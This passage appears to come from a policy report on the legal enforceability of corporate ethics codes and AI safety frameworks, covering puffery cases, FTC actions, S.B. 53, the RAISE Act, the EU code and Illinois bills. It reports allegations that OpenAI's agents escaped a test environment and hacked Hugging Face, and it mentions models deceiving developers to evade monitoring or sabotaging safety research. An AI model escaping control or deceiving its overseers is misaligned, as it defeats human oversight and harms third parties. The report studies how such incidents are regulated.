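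But vague wording does not always protect a company. The jeweller Signet's code said it made decisions about staff solely on merit, while shareholders alleged that managers had demanded sex from women in return for promotion. After the Cigna ruling, Signet asked a New York court to dismiss the claim as puffery. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* explains that the court refused because the Cigna ruling had not created an automatic rule for codes of conduct. Signet later settled for $240 million, according to the lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen. That sum also covered claims about Signet's customer loans.

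A successful suit of this kind only compensates investors for the fall in the share price, so the women at Signet had to bring their own case. Investor lawsuits therefore enforce ethics codes only indirectly, and only when breaking the code affects the share price.

### Specific promises that prove false

Consumer protection law covers more people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

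Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, began telling users in 2018 that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who had no way to turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It used some customers' photos to develop face recognition software for other businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them.

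Everalbum paid no fine because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The FTC can seek a penalty if the company later violates a settlement order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 over its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

States have similar laws, and two used them against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and its claims included deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land points out that Florida contrasts the harm with OpenAI's public statements, including its mission to ensure that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity", though a court may well consider a mission statement puffery.

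California's case rests on more specific statements. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says that it ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

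Bonta filed the suit on 16 November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

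No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's claim of constant oversight is closer to JinkoSolar's statement about its 24-hour teams than to Cigna's statements about integrity, because a court could check OpenAI's own records to see whether anyone was watching. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises, so Bonta could lose the argument about deception and still win a court order.

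Private groups are also suing under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. Advocacy groups can sometimes do so by pointing to the resources they spent responding to a company's conduct, but this is a harder case to make than the attorney general's.

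### Environmental claims in Europe

EU consumer law distinguishes between firm and vague promises, much as American law does. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by saying it follows a code of conduct and then breaking it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. These provisions mainly concern codes that several traders share, so a company's own principles may fall outside them. The directive's general ban on misleading statements would still apply.

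The EU has gone further on environmental claims. A 2024 directive, with national rules set to apply from September 2026, bans general claims such as "green" or "climate friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product has no effect on the climate if they rely on offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere. To advertise future environmental performance, a company needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and regular checks by an independent expert.

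These rules matter to AI companies because their data centres use so much electricity. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by about 29% since then, largely because it was building data centres. If it used the 2030 goal to sell an AI assistant to European consumers, it would need a plan that meets the directive's requirements. A company that advertised a "carbon-neutral chatbot" because it had bought offsets would break the rules even if it had paid for every offset. A climate target that appears only in a report to investors would probably fall outside the directive, which covers dealings with consumers.

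The European rules make vague environmental claims riskier than specific ones, whereas the American rulings on puffery make specific claims riskier. But the European ban on general claims covers only the environment, so a developer that calls its model "responsible" faces only the ordinary rules on misleading statements.

### California's S.B. 53

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a developer's own safety framework legally binding. The legislature wrote in the law that the major developers already made a practice of publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In a 2025 analysis of the bill, State Assembly staff called its approach "very light-touch".

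The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, must publish a framework. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
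- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- risks from models it uses only internally.

The law sets the thresholds for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same thresholds in its draft bill. The law covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful supervision.

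The developer must then follow its framework. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

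A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

The developer still makes most of the important decisions. It sets its own thresholds, chooses its safeguards, and decides what role outside assessors play. It can change the framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google could still have changed a framework of this kind, though not as quietly as it dropped its list of forbidden applications. A developer that says it will "consider appropriate measures" when a model becomes dangerous is also much harder to penalise than one that promises to stop training.

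*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this arrangement on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and that rules written too early may be the wrong ones. The state therefore lets developers design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. For this to work, according to Ziosi, California needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

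The first public allegation of a violation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the coding model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the watchdog believed this classification triggered extra protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI said the extra protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

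Before S.B. 53, OpenAI would have had the final say on what its framework meant. Now the attorney general can ask a court to interpret it. Bonta's November lawsuit, however, concerned the Hugging Face attack and relied on the older laws, which let him ask for changes in OpenAI's practices, whereas S.B. 53 provides only for fines.

S.B. 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain the gap. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, and even then the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI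 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report incidents and raises the fine for repeated violations. The version legislators first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for later violations. Illinois's S.B. 315 adds mandatory audits by independent third parties, but large developers there do not have to publish a framework until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

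Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have done so. Signatories that develop the most capable models must write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and explain why they consider each model's remaining risks acceptable. In return, they can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does.

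| | California's S.B. 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | No | No | The code is; the Act is not |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
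| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that stops following the code still has duties under the Act, so it gains less than one that drops a purely voluntary promise. But the fines are for breaches of the Act, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework may escape punishment if it can show that it met the Act's requirements another way.

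### A liability shield for publishing a framework

Under S.B. 3444, an Illinois bill of February 2026, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The developer could also have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had recommended similar alternatives to California in 2025.

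Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that critical harms under the bill meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with AI's help. OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

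Suppose a developer's published protocol requires testing whether its model will help with poisons, but an employee carelessly skips the test and the model then helps somebody poison 100 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families would argue that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, and the protocol would be useful evidence that it knew what to do. Under S.B. 3444, the protocol would help protect the developer, even though the employee didn't follow it. The families would have to prove intent or recklessness, not just carelessness. Recklessness usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

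The threshold could also have given the developer more protection after a larger disaster. If the same mistake had injured only 99 people, the shield would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the company's state of mind, so the bill set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

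A limit on liability can be reasonable when a single accident could bankrupt an industry. Since 1957, the United States has limited what nuclear power companies must pay after an accident, but it requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. S.B. 3444, as the legislature summarised it, offered developers protection but had no comparable provision for the people they might harm.

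S.B. 3444 was still in committee in the spring, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. In July, Illinois instead enacted S.B. 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. S.B. 3444 is still good evidence that at least one leading developer wanted published safety documents to reduce what it might owe to victims. Together, the two bills also show that a developer can support a liability shield and an audit requirement in the same state within months, so neither position alone is a reliable guide to its attitude to accountability.

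### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a court can punish a company for breaking a firm promise but not for refusing to make one, the company has a reason to promise less. Cigna's annual reports may be an example. The February 2014 report said that the company had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules, and the February 2015 report left this out. However, the change was not a response to the shareholders' lawsuit, which came a year later, and the court thought the change probably reflected uncertainty about new health care laws.

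Anthropic's conduct is more suggestive. In December 2025, just before S.B. 53 took effect, it published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the policy's commitment to pause. A company worried about enforcement might well do this, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and competition would have pushed it in the same direction even without the law.

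This evidence is weak. A better test would compare frameworks from before and after January 2026 and count the commitments specific enough for an outsider to check. If enforcement discourages such commitments, their number should fall more among developers that S.B. 53 covers than among those below its revenue threshold. The law may also lead developers that used to publish little to make more of them, since they now have to address all ten subjects.

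The public could sometimes benefit if companies promised less. In the worked example based on Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public's expected gain would rise from 5 to 24 once people knew that a code was weak, and the fear of a lawsuit might make the industry admit this. But if that fear made a sincere company replace a code worth 40 with one worth 5, the expected gain would fall from 40 to 24. Enforcement therefore helps most against companies that did not intend to keep their promises, and it may do harm if it frightens sincere companies into promising less.

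Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring certain precautions regardless of what a company promises, as Illinois does with audits. They would then have to decide which precautions are adequate, a judgment that S.B. 53 leaves mostly to the developers.
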